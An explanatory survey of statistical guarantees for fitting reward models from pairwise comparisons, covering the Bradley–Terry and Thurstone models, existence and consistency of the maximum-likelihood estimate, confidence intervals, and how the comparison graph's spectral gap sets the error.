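# Statistical guarantees for learning rewards from pairwise comparisons

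## Scores, comparisons and what a guarantee promises

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Developers of language models fit it to pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another model reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers then use the fitted scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Statistical guarantees for this kind of learning are theorems about how close the fitted scores come to the scores behind the judgments, and about how many comparisons are needed and of which pairs. The problem is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the 1920s and list chess, wine tasting and college sports among its uses.

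One data point consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a judgment of which response is better. It includes no scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a typical procedure. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 training prompts, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model was a language model with its last layer removed and a single number as its output. Datasets have since grown a great deal. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million, with language models doing most of the labeling and filtering.

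These datasets contain many responses but few comparisons of each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 language models 1.7 million times, more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Connecting all the responses would take at least N − 1 comparisons. Separate scores for all of them therefore cannot be estimated, and the theory of reward models must assume something about how the reward depends on the text. The older theory, which deals with few items and many comparisons of each, is still the place to begin because the later theorems reuse its model and its measures of error.

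### From a difference in reward to a probability

Write r for the reward function, the unknown function that gives each prompt and response a score. In the oldest setting there is no prompt, and r is one number per item. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that a judge prefers A to B with probability

sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, two items with equal rewards each have a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better item a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it 0.95. Zermelo proposed the model for chess at the end of the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Under the model, odds multiply, so if judges prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1.

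Thurstone's model, from 1927, has the same form with a different curve. The cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, Φ, takes the place of the sigmoid. Sun and colleagues show where each curve could come from when the judges are human annotators. Suppose every response has a fixed reward, each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever sum is larger. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley–Terry model results; if it follows a normal distribution, Thurstone's does. (The same formula also comes out if the randomness lies in the single judgment and not in who makes it.)

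The link function converts a difference in rewards into a probability of preference. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) treat the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as cases of one family, with a known link F that satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so the order in which a judge sees the two items makes no difference. A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 under Bradley–Terry and 0.52 under Thurstone, a 90% preference to gaps of 2.20 and 1.28, and a 99% preference to gaps of 4.60 and 2.33. The ratio between the two scales rises from 1.6 to 2.0 over this range. For pairs anywhere near even, the choice of F is therefore mostly a change of units, which fits the remark of Hamilton and colleagues that the fitted models are usually very similar.

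Both models make a stronger assumption, that a single score per response underlies the judgments. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the data, without latent scores. Even so, the most common objective for reward models is based on Bradley–Terry, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

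### The likelihood is a logistic regression

The usual way to fit the model is to take the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rewards under which the observed comparisons are most probable. Under Bradley–Terry this turns out to be a very familiar calculation. For each comparison of A with B, write a row of numbers with +1 in A's column, −1 in B's column and zeros elsewhere. The product of that row with the list of all scores is r(A) − r(B). Let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and let p be the model's probability that A wins. The comparison then contributes

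y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood, with p = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). This is logistic regression without an intercept, and the scores are its coefficients.

The formula does not require a separate score for each item. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) replace the +1 and −1 with the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, which gives a reward that is linear in those features. With a neural network for r, the same expression becomes the standard training loss, the average of −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A network is harder to fit, however. With one score per item the problem is convex, so a search that keeps improving the fit cannot get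 stuck at a false optimum (though convexity does not guarantee that a finite optimum exists). This does not hold for networks in general, so Sun and colleagues have to include the distance between the fitted network and the best possible one in their theorem as an extra condition.

Theorems of this kind also usually assume that the judgments are independent. Data from rankings fit that assumption poorly. The InstructGPT paper reports that comparisons within a ranking were so correlated that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so each ranking was treated as a unit instead. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but not 36 independent judgments, which matters when deciding what to count as n in a bound that shrinks with the number of comparisons n.

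### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the differences between those rewards. The preference probabilities therefore stay the same, and no amount of comparison data can reveal the change. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, as long as judges only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a function f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. It also shows that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy in the usual training objective, so the ambiguity does not affect the choice among responses to a given prompt.

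The error in the reward is undefined until somebody fixes the additive constant. For a single list of items, this can be done by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by setting one reference item to zero, provided the comparisons connect all the items. For rewards that depend on a prompt, the analogous step is to make each prompt's responses average zero. The InstructGPT researchers took a weaker step, adding one number to the whole model so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero. This fixes the overall level but does not change the offsets between prompts. Those offsets come from the assumed form of the reward, so a higher raw score on one prompt than on another is not evidence of a better response. Comparisons across prompts, which the theory of Sun and colleagues allows, would supply that evidence.

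The scale of the rewards, by contrast, can be estimated from comparison data, because doubling every reward changes how often one option is preferred to another, for example from 73% of the time to 88%.

### Ten comparisons of one pair

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The likelihood is p^7 (1 − p)^3, which peaks at p = 0.7. The estimated gap is the value that the sigmoid maps to 0.7:

ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.85.

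With scores that sum to zero, A gets 0.42 and B gets −0.42.

As a function of the gap, the log-likelihood of one comparison has slope y − p and second derivative −p(1 − p). The size of the second derivative, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one comparison determines the gap. Here it is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Information from independent comparisons adds up, so ten of them give 2.1, and the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√2.1, or about 0.69. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero, so ten comparisons are not enough to tell which response is better. With 70 wins in 100, the standard error falls to 0.22, and reaching 0.1 at this win rate takes about 476 comparisons.

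The information p(1 − p) is largest at an even match, where it equals 1/4. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. Estimating the score gap with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 comparisons of an evenly matched pair and around 10,000 of a pair that judges decide the same way 99 times in 100. The lopsided pair is easier to judge, but a near-certain verdict gives almost no information about whether the gap is 4 or 6.

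Agreement between labelers gives a rough estimate of how much information real comparisons carry. If two labelers independently prefer the first item in a pair with the same probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the comparison's information, p(1 − p). InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so under this assumption the average comparison carried about 0.14, a little over half the maximum of 0.25.

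The same factor explains why nearly every theorem on the subject limits how large the rewards may be. Shah and colleagues require every score to lie between −B and B, and prove that the worst-case error grows without limit if B may be arbitrarily large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most lopsided pair has information of about 0.10 when B = 1 and about 0.0025 when B = 3.

### Which error a theorem bounds

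Two theorems can both guarantee "small error" in quite different senses. For example, suppose three responses to one prompt have true rewards A = 1.0, B = 0.9 and C = −1.9, and that of every 100 comparisons, 98 compare A with B, one compares A with C and one compares B with C. The table shows how three wrong estimates of these rewards perform.

| Estimate | A, B, C | Worst item | Weighted by the data | Worst predicted preference | Pairs in the right order | Regret |
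|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swapped | 0.9, 1.0, −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0.1 |
| All doubled | 2.0, 1.8, −3.8 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| C misjudged | 0.0, −0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1 of 3 | 2.9 |

The error in predicted preferences is the distance between the estimated and the true probability that a judge prefers one response to another. It is the quantity closest to the data, and proofs often bound it first. Sun and colleagues convert it to an error in rewards by dividing by p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability, so the same error in preferences means a larger error in rewards when p is near 0 or 1. Estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 shifts the reward gap between the two responses by 0.04, while estimating 0.99 instead of 0.98 shifts it by 0.70. This is why the doubled estimate's rewards are off by up to 1.9 even though its worst error in preferences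 is about the same as the swapped estimate's.

Error in the rewards themselves can be measured in several ways. Two are the average squared error over items and the error on the worst item. A bound on the worst item is harder to prove but more useful because, as Fang and colleagues note, it yields a correct ranking whenever the true scores are far enough apart. A third measure is the square root of the average squared error in the gap between two items' scores, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. Shah and colleagues write it with the Laplacian, a matrix that records these frequencies, and observe that it is the natural measure for predicting new comparisons like the old ones. It gives little weight to errors on pairs that were rarely compared. For example, the estimate that puts C on top has a weighted error of 0.42, the same as the harmless doubled estimate, because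 C hardly ever appears in the data.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to order responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best response. This holds when the order is perfect, but when it isn't, accuracy gives a swap of two nearly equal responses the same weight as a disastrous error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports experiments in which accuracy tracked the quality of the resulting policy, but reward models with similar accuracy led to noticeably different regret. Measured accuracy also depends on the reference labels, which are noisy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers outside the training set 69.6%. Because of the noise, these figures don't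 show that the models misordered more than a quarter of the pairs. In the example of the ten comparisons, a perfect ranker would match only seven of the ten labels.

Regret is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first, averaged over prompts. It measures the error that would affect a user of the model and ignores mistakes among responses that nobody would choose. Zhu and colleagues judge an estimated reward by its regret, but this measure leaves out the training process. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly if its scores vary too little across the responses that the policy currently produces.

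### Upper bounds, lower bounds and probability 1 − δ

An upper bound guarantees that a particular estimator's error stays below a certain amount for every true reward in a stated class. A lower bound shows that, for any possible estimator, the class contains some true reward on which the error is at least a certain amount. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve at a given sample size. When the upper bound for a practical method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, the rate is settled, and no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than that factor.

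Shah and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the error. For d items and n comparisons, the best achievable squared error, weighted by the data, is of order d/n, and maximum likelihood achieves this. Twice as many items therefore require twice as many comparisons for the same error, and halving the unsquared error requires four times as many. The rate describes how the error shrinks as n grows, but the constants depend on the link and on the limit B, and the proofs do not make them small, so a practitioner can seldom use the rate to work out how large the error is at a given n.

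Because judgments are random, an unlucky sample can mislead any method, and a guarantee has to allow for that. Some theorems bound the average error over all samples that might have occurred. Others hold "with probability at least 1 − δ": for all but a fraction δ of possible samples, the error stays under the bound. The randomness is in the data, and the true reward stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a reward with d features, again with the error weighted by the data:

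error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Because δ enters through a logarithm, lowering the chance of failure loosens the guarantee only slightly. Going from a 5% to a 0.05% chance adds 4.6 to d, which is negligible for a model with a thousand features.

The same paper gives a lower bound that shows how much the choice of error matters. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the top-scoring response under the maximum-likelihood estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The regret stays at or above this bound even as comparisons accumulate and the weighted error goes to zero. The data in this problem lack coverage, meaning that the compared pairs do not adequately represent the responses on which the reward will be used.

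## When a best-fitting score exists and converges to the truth (1929 to 2023)

Zermelo's paper of 1929 and Bradley and Terry's of 1952 give every item its own score and assume nothing that links one item's score to another's. The maximum-likelihood estimate then has a simple description. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero yields one equation per item:

number of comparisons item i won = sum of its predicted win probabilities over all the comparisons it took part in.

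Zermelo also found a way to solve these equations. As Fang and colleagues set it out, the method works with the strengths γ = e^r and repeatedly replaces each item's strength by

γ_i ← (wins of i) / Σ_j n_ij/(γ_i + γ_j),

where n_ij is the number of times judges compared i with j. For some data, however, the equations have no finite solution. An item that never won would need predicted probabilities that add up to zero, and the sigmoid never reaches zero.

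### Ford's condition

Ford showed in 1957 that a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, each group contains an item that beat an item in the other group. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the result to both Zermelo and Ford and state an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item.

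The condition is necessary because, without it, the items can be split into two groups where no item in one ever lost to an item in the other. If the groups met, raising every score in the unbeaten group by the same amount makes each result between the groups more probable and changes no prediction within either group. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, and no finite scores maximize it. If the groups never met, any gap fits equally well and the estimate isn't unique. When the condition holds, spreading the scores apart without limit always makes at least one observed win extremely improbable, because some item with a falling score had beaten one with a rising score. The log-likelihood therefore eventually falls however the scores are spread apart, and because it is concave, it has a single peak.

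Take four items and compare each pair once. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. By symmetry A, B and C get the same score. If D lies g below them, the log-likelihood is

3 ln(1/2) + 3 ln sigmoid(g).

This equals −2.46 at g = 2 and −2.10 at g = 5, and it rises towards −2.08 as g grows but never reaches it, so D's score relative to the others goes to minus infinity. If D then beats A in a rematch, every split of the items has wins in both directions, and D's score becomes finite. The equations give −0.95 for D, −0.19 for A, and 0.57 each for B and C, so a single upset is enough to put D about 1.5 below the best items.

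This problem also occurs in real datasets. In *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2020) had to remove the players who never won or never lost before fitting the model to the 2017 season of men's professional tennis. This left 203 players.

Regularization avoids the problem by subtracting a penalty, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, from the log-likelihood. A finite and unique estimate then exists whatever the outcomes. In the example without the rematch, D's score is 1.04 below the others with λ = 1, 2.65 below with λ = 0.1 and 4.48 below with λ = 0.01. The comparisons show that D is worse, but the penalty determines the size of the gap. Finding the most probable scores under a normal Bayesian prior is the same calculation, and Fang and colleagues mention another prior that amounts to adding fictitious comparisons to the data. The limit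 B that Shah and colleagues place on the scores also keeps the estimate finite, though Bong and Rinaldo object that nobody knows B in practice.

### When the number of items grows

In classical large-sample theory, the number of unknowns stays fixed as observations accumulate, and the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the truth with approximately normal errors. This argument does not apply to comparison data as items are added, because each new item brings a new unknown score. A tournament where all d items meet once has d(d − 1)/2 results, but only d − 1 of them involve any given item, and each of those also depends on an opponent's unknown score. In the extreme case where each item appears in only one comparison, adding more items and comparisons does not improve the estimate of any score.

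The average error can be small even when some scores are badly wrong. If 100 scores out of 10,000 are off by 1 and the rest are exact, the average squared error is only 0.01. Han and colleagues raise this point about earlier results for sparse data, which bounded only the average error and so did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap between a particular pair. Uniform consistency is a stronger property, which means that the largest error over all items goes to zero.

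Simons and Yao proved uniform consistency in 1999 for complete graphs, in which every pair meets the same number of times. The proof, as Han and colleagues summarize it, starts with the item whose score the estimate overstates most. That item's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Unless the estimate also overstated nearly all of its opponents by almost as much, the predicted wins would exceed the actual ones by more than chance can explain. Similarly, the estimate must understate nearly all opponents of the most understated item by about as much as it understates that item. In a complete graph these two items share their opponents, so some opponent's error is close to both extremes. The extremes must then be close to each other, and because the scores have a fixed overall level, all the errors are small.

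The drawback is the amount of data, since a complete tournament of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons.

### Sparse random graphs

Most later work assumes that judges compare each pair of items with some probability q, independently of the other pairs, and that each chosen pair receives L comparisons. The result is an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each item has about dq opponents. (The papers usually write n for the number of items and p for the probability. Here d remains the number of items and p the probability of winning.)

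No method can work if q is much below (ln d)/d, because the graph is then disconnected. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) points out that at least one item will probably have no comparisons. Comparing each pair more times doesn't help an item that has no opponents. At this threshold the graph has about (d ln d)/2 pairs. For 1,000 items, that is around 3,450 pairs, or seven opponents per item. Preference data for language models fall well below this threshold.

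Han and colleagues proved uniform consistency for q as small as (ln d)³/d, provided the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest stays bounded. Simons and Yao's argument fails on such sparse graphs because two items typically have no common opponents. The new proof instead starts from the most overstated item and keeps adding opponents whose errors are similar, until the set contains more than half of all items. It builds a second set in the same way from the most understated item. Because each set contains more than half of the items, the two must overlap, and an item in the overlap connects the two extremes.

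The resulting bound shrinks slowly, like 1/ln(dq), and the simulated errors were still large. When all items were equally strong, the largest relative error in any item's estimated strength averaged 0.48 for 1,000 items with about 330 comparisons each, and 0.32 for 15,000 items with about 889 each.

Two other papers prove uniform consistency all the way down to the connectivity threshold. Chen, Fan and colleagues did so for the regularized estimate, and Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, for the plain maximum-likelihood estimate. If q is at least a large enough multiple of (ln d)/d and the range of the scores stays bounded, then with probability close to 1

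largest error ≤ C √(ln d/(dqL)).

Here dqL is roughly the number of comparisons each item takes part in. Chen, Gao and Zhang also bound the average squared error by a constant times 1/(dqL). Since the total number of comparisons n is about d²qL/2, this bound is of order d/n, the same rate that Shah and colleagues found for the error weighted by the data. Bounding the error of the worst item instead of the average therefore multiplies the squared-error bound by a factor of only ln d, or about 7 for 1,000 items. The constant C is a bigger problem, because the known bounds grow exponentially with the range of the scores.

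The size of the multiple of (ln d)/d matters in practice. When Han and colleagues simulated graphs with q equal to (ln d)/d, no dataset satisfied Ford's condition. A single item without a win violates the condition. If all items are equally strong and each chosen pair meets once, the expected number of such items is about d·e^(−dq/2). At dq = ln d this is √d, or 32 items out of 1,000. It drops to 1 at dq = 2 ln d and to 0.03 at dq = 3 ln d. The multiple must therefore be above 2 even in this easiest case, and unequal items require more. For graphs of any shape, Bong and Rinaldo show that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the comparisons connect the items well enough.

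The bound on the largest error also determines how many comparisons it takes to find the best k items. If these all score at least Δ more than the rest, the estimated top k is correct when every estimate is off by less than Δ/2. Chen, Fan and colleagues show that a number of comparisons of order (d ln d)/Δ² is enough, and that no method can succeed with a smaller order. Chen, Gao and Zhang work out the constant for maximum likelihood. For the top 10 of 1,000 items and a gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference, their formula gives about 580 comparisons per item when all the other scores sit just below the gap. If the scores may spread over a range of 3, it gives about 2,900. These are large-d approximations, but they show how quickly lopsided comparisons increase the number needed.

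### The leave-one-out argument

The difficult part of these proofs is bounding the largest error in any item's score. If we knew the true scores of item m's opponents, the error in m's score would be roughly its luck (actual wins minus expected wins) divided by the information in its comparisons. Standard inequalities for sums of independent variables would then bound the luck of all d items at once. But the opponents' scores are estimated from data that include m's own comparisons. For instance, an opponent that m beat by luck gets an estimated score that is too low. The errors in the opponents' scores therefore depend on m's results, and the standard inequalities don't apply.

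Chen, Fan and colleagues got around this by studying what happens when one item is left out. Chen, Gao and Zhang used a somewhat different version.

1. Show that with high probability every estimated score lies within 5 of the true one. The proof first establishes a bound of 4 for an estimate with a tiny penalty, λ = 1/d, and then shows that removing the penalty changes the scores by at most a multiple of 1/√d. This rules out runaway scores like D's and keeps the information p(1 − p) away from zero for every pair.
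2. Bound the total error. Apart from a common shift of all scores, the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction at a rate of at least a constant times dq. Comparing this curvature with the slope at the true scores bounds the sum of squared errors by a constant times 1/(qL).
3. Delete item m with all its comparisons, and refit the other d − 1 scores. The refitted scores cannot depend on which opponents m met or on how those comparisons turned out. This refit exists only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it.
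4. Show that deleting m barely changes the other scores. The deletion removes only about dq pairs out of d²q/2, and the sum of squared changes is at most a constant times 1/(dqL), which is smaller than the bound on the total error by a factor of d.
5. Return to m's own equation and replace its opponents' estimates with the refitted scores. The error of m now consists of its luck, the errors of the refitted scores averaged over its opponents, and the small change caused by the replacement. The refitted scores are independent of m's comparisons, so the standard inequalities apply again.

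The bound on how far the other scores move contains the largest error, which the proof is trying to bound. Chen, Gao and Zhang therefore substitute each inequality into the other and solve for the largest error. This works when dq is a large enough multiple of ln d, which is where the condition on q comes from.

### Normal errors and confidence intervals

A bound with an unspecified constant C can't provide an error bar for a particular item, which requires the distribution of the error. Simons and Yao showed that the error is approximately normal for complete graphs. Han and colleagues extended their method to sparser graphs, but only for q well above (ln d)^(1/5)/d^(1/10). That expression is still 0.42 for a million items, so the theorem covers only graphs in which judges compare a large share of all pairs. The method approximates the inverse of the information matrix entry by entry, and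 the approximation worsens quickly as q falls.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, avoid inverting the matrix. They show that for every item i

estimated score − true score ≈ (actual wins − expected wins) / Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all of i's comparisons. This is the error one would get if the opponents' scores were known exactly. Opponents' errors largely cancel when an item has many opponents, so to a first approximation they drop out.

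The proof must show that the neglected remainder is much smaller than the main term, and leaving out one item gives too weak a bound. Gao and colleagues write an equation in which each item's remainder depends on an average of its opponents' remainders, then leave out two items at a time to separate an opponent's remainder from the item's own comparisons. Their result needs only one comparison per pair and holds when dq, the average number of opponents per item, is well above (ln d)^1.5, which is about 18 for 1,000 items. Fang and colleagues describe a different method that works right at the connectivity threshold but needs at least (d ln d)² comparisons of each chosen pair, or about 48 million for 1,000 items.

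In the formula for the error, the variance of the numerator equals the denominator. The standard error of a score is therefore 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

estimated score ± 1.96/√(Σ p(1 − p)),

with p computed from the fitted scores. An item with 100 comparisons against equally strong opponents has information of 25 and a standard error of 0.2, so its interval extends 0.39 either way. For the gap between two items the variances add, which gives ±0.55 if both have 100 such comparisons. The two items need not have met.

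Han and colleagues tested intervals for such gaps in 5,000 simulated datasets per setting. With 100 equally strong items and about 10 comparisons per item, Ford's condition failed in 70% of the datasets, so no interval existed. When one existed, it contained the true gap about 93% of the time. With 500 items and about 23 comparisons per item, the failure rate fell to 1%, but it rose to 56% when the strongest item was about 22 times as strong as the weakest. With about 56 comparisons per item, there were no failures in either case, and the intervals contained the true gap between 94% and 95% of the time. These graphs were sparser than Han and colleagues' normality theorem allows, but a later theorem by Gao and colleagues helps explain why the intervals still worked.

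An interval for an item's score does not directly give an interval for its rank, because the rank also depends on every other item's score. Gao and colleagues handle this by combining the usual interval for the item of interest with slightly wider ones for all the others, so that all the intervals hold at once. Items whose intervals lie entirely above or below that of the chosen item then limit its possible ranks. They also prove that maximum likelihood achieves the smallest possible constant in the average squared error. Ranking items by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, a popular alternative, achieves the same rate but with a larger constant, unless all items are equally strong.

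All these results for sparse data assume a random comparison graph in which every item has about the same number of opponents. According to Fang and colleagues, Han and Xu (2025) proved the first normality results for fixed comparison graphs, in a model that also covers rankings of more than two items. Han and Xu's theorem allows some items to have many more comparisons than others, as long as the ratio of the largest number to the smallest does not grow too fast. Like the rest of this theory, it assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on their outcomes. A knockout tournament violates this assumption because only winners play again.

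## How the pattern of comparisons sets the error (2012 to 2026)

Real comparison graphs are rarely as even as random ones. Tennis players mostly meet others of their own generation, and a developer may compare each new language model with only one reference model. Someone who can make 1,000 comparisons among ten items could divide them among all 45 pairs, the nine pairs that include one reference item, or the nine neighboring pairs of a chain. The chain gives almost four times the total squared error of using all 45 pairs. The graph's Laplacian matrix accounts for the difference.

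### The Laplacian and its spectral gap

Let f_ij be the fraction of the n comparisons that pit item i against item j. The Laplacian L is a matrix with d rows and d columns. It has −f_ij in row i and column j, and its diagonal holds the fraction of comparisons in which each item takes part. (In the previous section L was the number of comparisons per pair. Here that number is m.) For any list v of d numbers,

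vᵀLv = Σ f_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. If v holds the errors in the fitted scores, this is the squared error weighted by the data.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the spectral gap. Among errors that sum to zero, λ₂ is the smallest possible ratio of the data-weighted squared error to the total squared error. A small gap therefore means the scores can be badly wrong while the differences between compared items are nearly right. The gap is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

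The earlier example with 98 comparisons of A with B, one of A with C and one of B with C has a gap of 0.03. The estimate that misjudged C was off by −1, −1 and 2. Its data-weighted squared error is 0.18 and its total squared error is 6. Their ratio, 0.03, equals the gap, so this is the kind of error that the comparisons are worst at detecting. An even split of the 100 comparisons would raise the gap to 1, the maximum for three items. The eigenvalues of L add to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1), and only an even spread over all pairs reaches this value.

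Papers use "spectral gap" for quantities on three different scales. One is λ₂, the gap of L itself. Multiplying L by n gives a Laplacian of counts, whose gap nλ₂ grows as data accumulate. Dividing each entry of L by the geometric mean of the two items' diagonal entries gives the degree-normalized Laplacian, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 whatever the number of items.

### Rank Centrality, a walk towards the winners

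Negahban, Oh and Shah's *Rank Centrality* (2012) introduced a method that estimates the scores from a random walk over the items, without a likelihood. At each step, the walk picks each of the current item's opponents with probability 1/D, where D is at least the largest number of opponents any item has. It then moves to that opponent with probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two items that the opponent won, and otherwise stays put. The long-run share of time spent on each item estimates its strength γ = e^r, up to a common factor.

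Chen, Fan and colleagues explain why this recovers the right answer when the observed shares equal the true probabilities. If the walker is on item i with probability proportional to γ_i, the flow from i to j is proportional to

γ_i · γ_j/(γ_i + γ_j),

which is also the flow from j to i. The two flows cancel for every pair, so the probabilities stay as they are. With finite data the shares are noisy, and the error depends on how far the noise shifts the long-run probabilities. The shift is large when the walker rarely crosses from one part of the graph to another.

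The error bound for a general graph, with m comparisons of each chosen pair, is

relative error ≤ C b^(5/2) (κ/ξ) √(ln d/(mD)).

The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the vector of true strengths. Here b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, κ is the ratio of the largest number of opponents to the smallest, D is the largest number of opponents, and ξ is the spectral gap of an unbiased random walk on the comparison graph, on the degree-normalized scale. Ignoring logarithms and b, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows like dκ²/ξ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. Negahban and colleagues advise anyone who can choose the pairs to choose a graph with a large gap. The factor b^(5/2) is already 148 when the scores span a range of 2.

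### Upper and lower bounds for any graph

The constants in the d/n rate that Shah and colleagues proved for scores between −B and B depend on the link F through two numbers. One, γ, is the smallest second derivative of −ln F over the possible score gaps. (It has nothing to do with the strengths γ_i.) The other, ζ, is the steepest slope of F divided by p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair allowed. With the noise scale set to 1, the worst-case expected error weighted by the data satisfies

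c₁ d/(ζn) ≤ squared error ≤ c₂ (ζ²/γ²) d/n.

The upper bound applies to maximum likelihood, and the lower bound applies to every estimator once n exceeds a constant times tr(L⁺)/(ζB²). L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalue at zero, so tr(L⁺) is the sum of 1/λ_i over the nonzero eigenvalues. For any t ≥ 1, the error exceeds t times the upper bound with probability at most e^(−t).

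No property of the graph appears in either bound except through the condition on n. For the ordinary squared error, summed over items, it matters a great deal:

(c₃/n) · max{d², S} ≤ squared error ≤ c₄ (ζ²/γ²) d/(λ₂n).

With the eigenvalues ordered from smallest to largest, S is the largest value, over all k from 2 to d, of the sum of 1/λ_i from i = ⌈0.99k⌉ to k. For k = 2 the sum is 1/λ₂, so S is at least 1/λ₂. The upper and lower bounds can therefore differ by as much as a factor of d.

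The constants are also far apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model with B = 1, γ is 0.105 and ζ is 2.38, so the data-weighted bounds differ by a factor of about 1,200 even if c₁ equals c₂. (The paper gives 0.25 and 1.43 for this case, which does not fit its own definitions.)

The proof of the upper bound sets the curvature of the likelihood against the noise in its gradient. Write ℓ for the average negative log-likelihood, g for its gradient at the true scores, and Δ for the error of the estimate. Each comparison contributes curvature of at least γ along the difference between its two items, so moving from the truth by Δ raises ℓ by at least a constant times γΔᵀLΔ, plus the linear term g·Δ. The estimate fits the data at least as well as the truth does, which means that ℓ cannot have risen. The linear term must therefore outweigh the curvature:

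cγ ΔᵀLΔ ≤ −g·Δ ≤ √(gᵀL⁺g) · √(ΔᵀLΔ).

Dividing both ends by √(ΔᵀLΔ) bounds the data-weighted error by a multiple of √(gᵀL⁺g), which contains only noise. The gradient g is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, each pointing along the difference between two compared items, so its covariance is roughly L/n. Multiplying by L⁺ cancels L, so gᵀL⁺g is about (d − 1)/n for any connected graph. This holds even when the graph has a weak link, because both the curvature and the noise are small along that link. Dividing by λ₂ then gives the bound on the ordinary squared error.

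To prove the lower bound, Shah and colleagues construct a set of score vectors that grows exponentially with d. The vectors are far enough apart that mistaking one for another is a sizeable error, but they predict such similar outcomes that n comparisons can't reliably identify the true one.

### Which graphs to use

The total squared error is at least of order d²/n, and a graph achieves this order if λ₂ is of order 1/d, the largest order possible. Complete graphs meet this condition, as do stars, in which every comparison involves one central item, and expanders, sparse graphs in which every group of items has many links to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend low-degree expanders when the number of comparisons is limited, because a complete graph needs at least d(d − 1)/2 comparisons and an expander needs only a constant multiple of d.

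Paths, cycles and barbells are strictly worse, with bounds that place the error between d³/n and d⁴/n. In a barbell, the items are split into two halves, with every pair compared within each half and only one pair compared across them. The bounds do not settle the case of a square grid, where the error lies between d²/n and d³/n.

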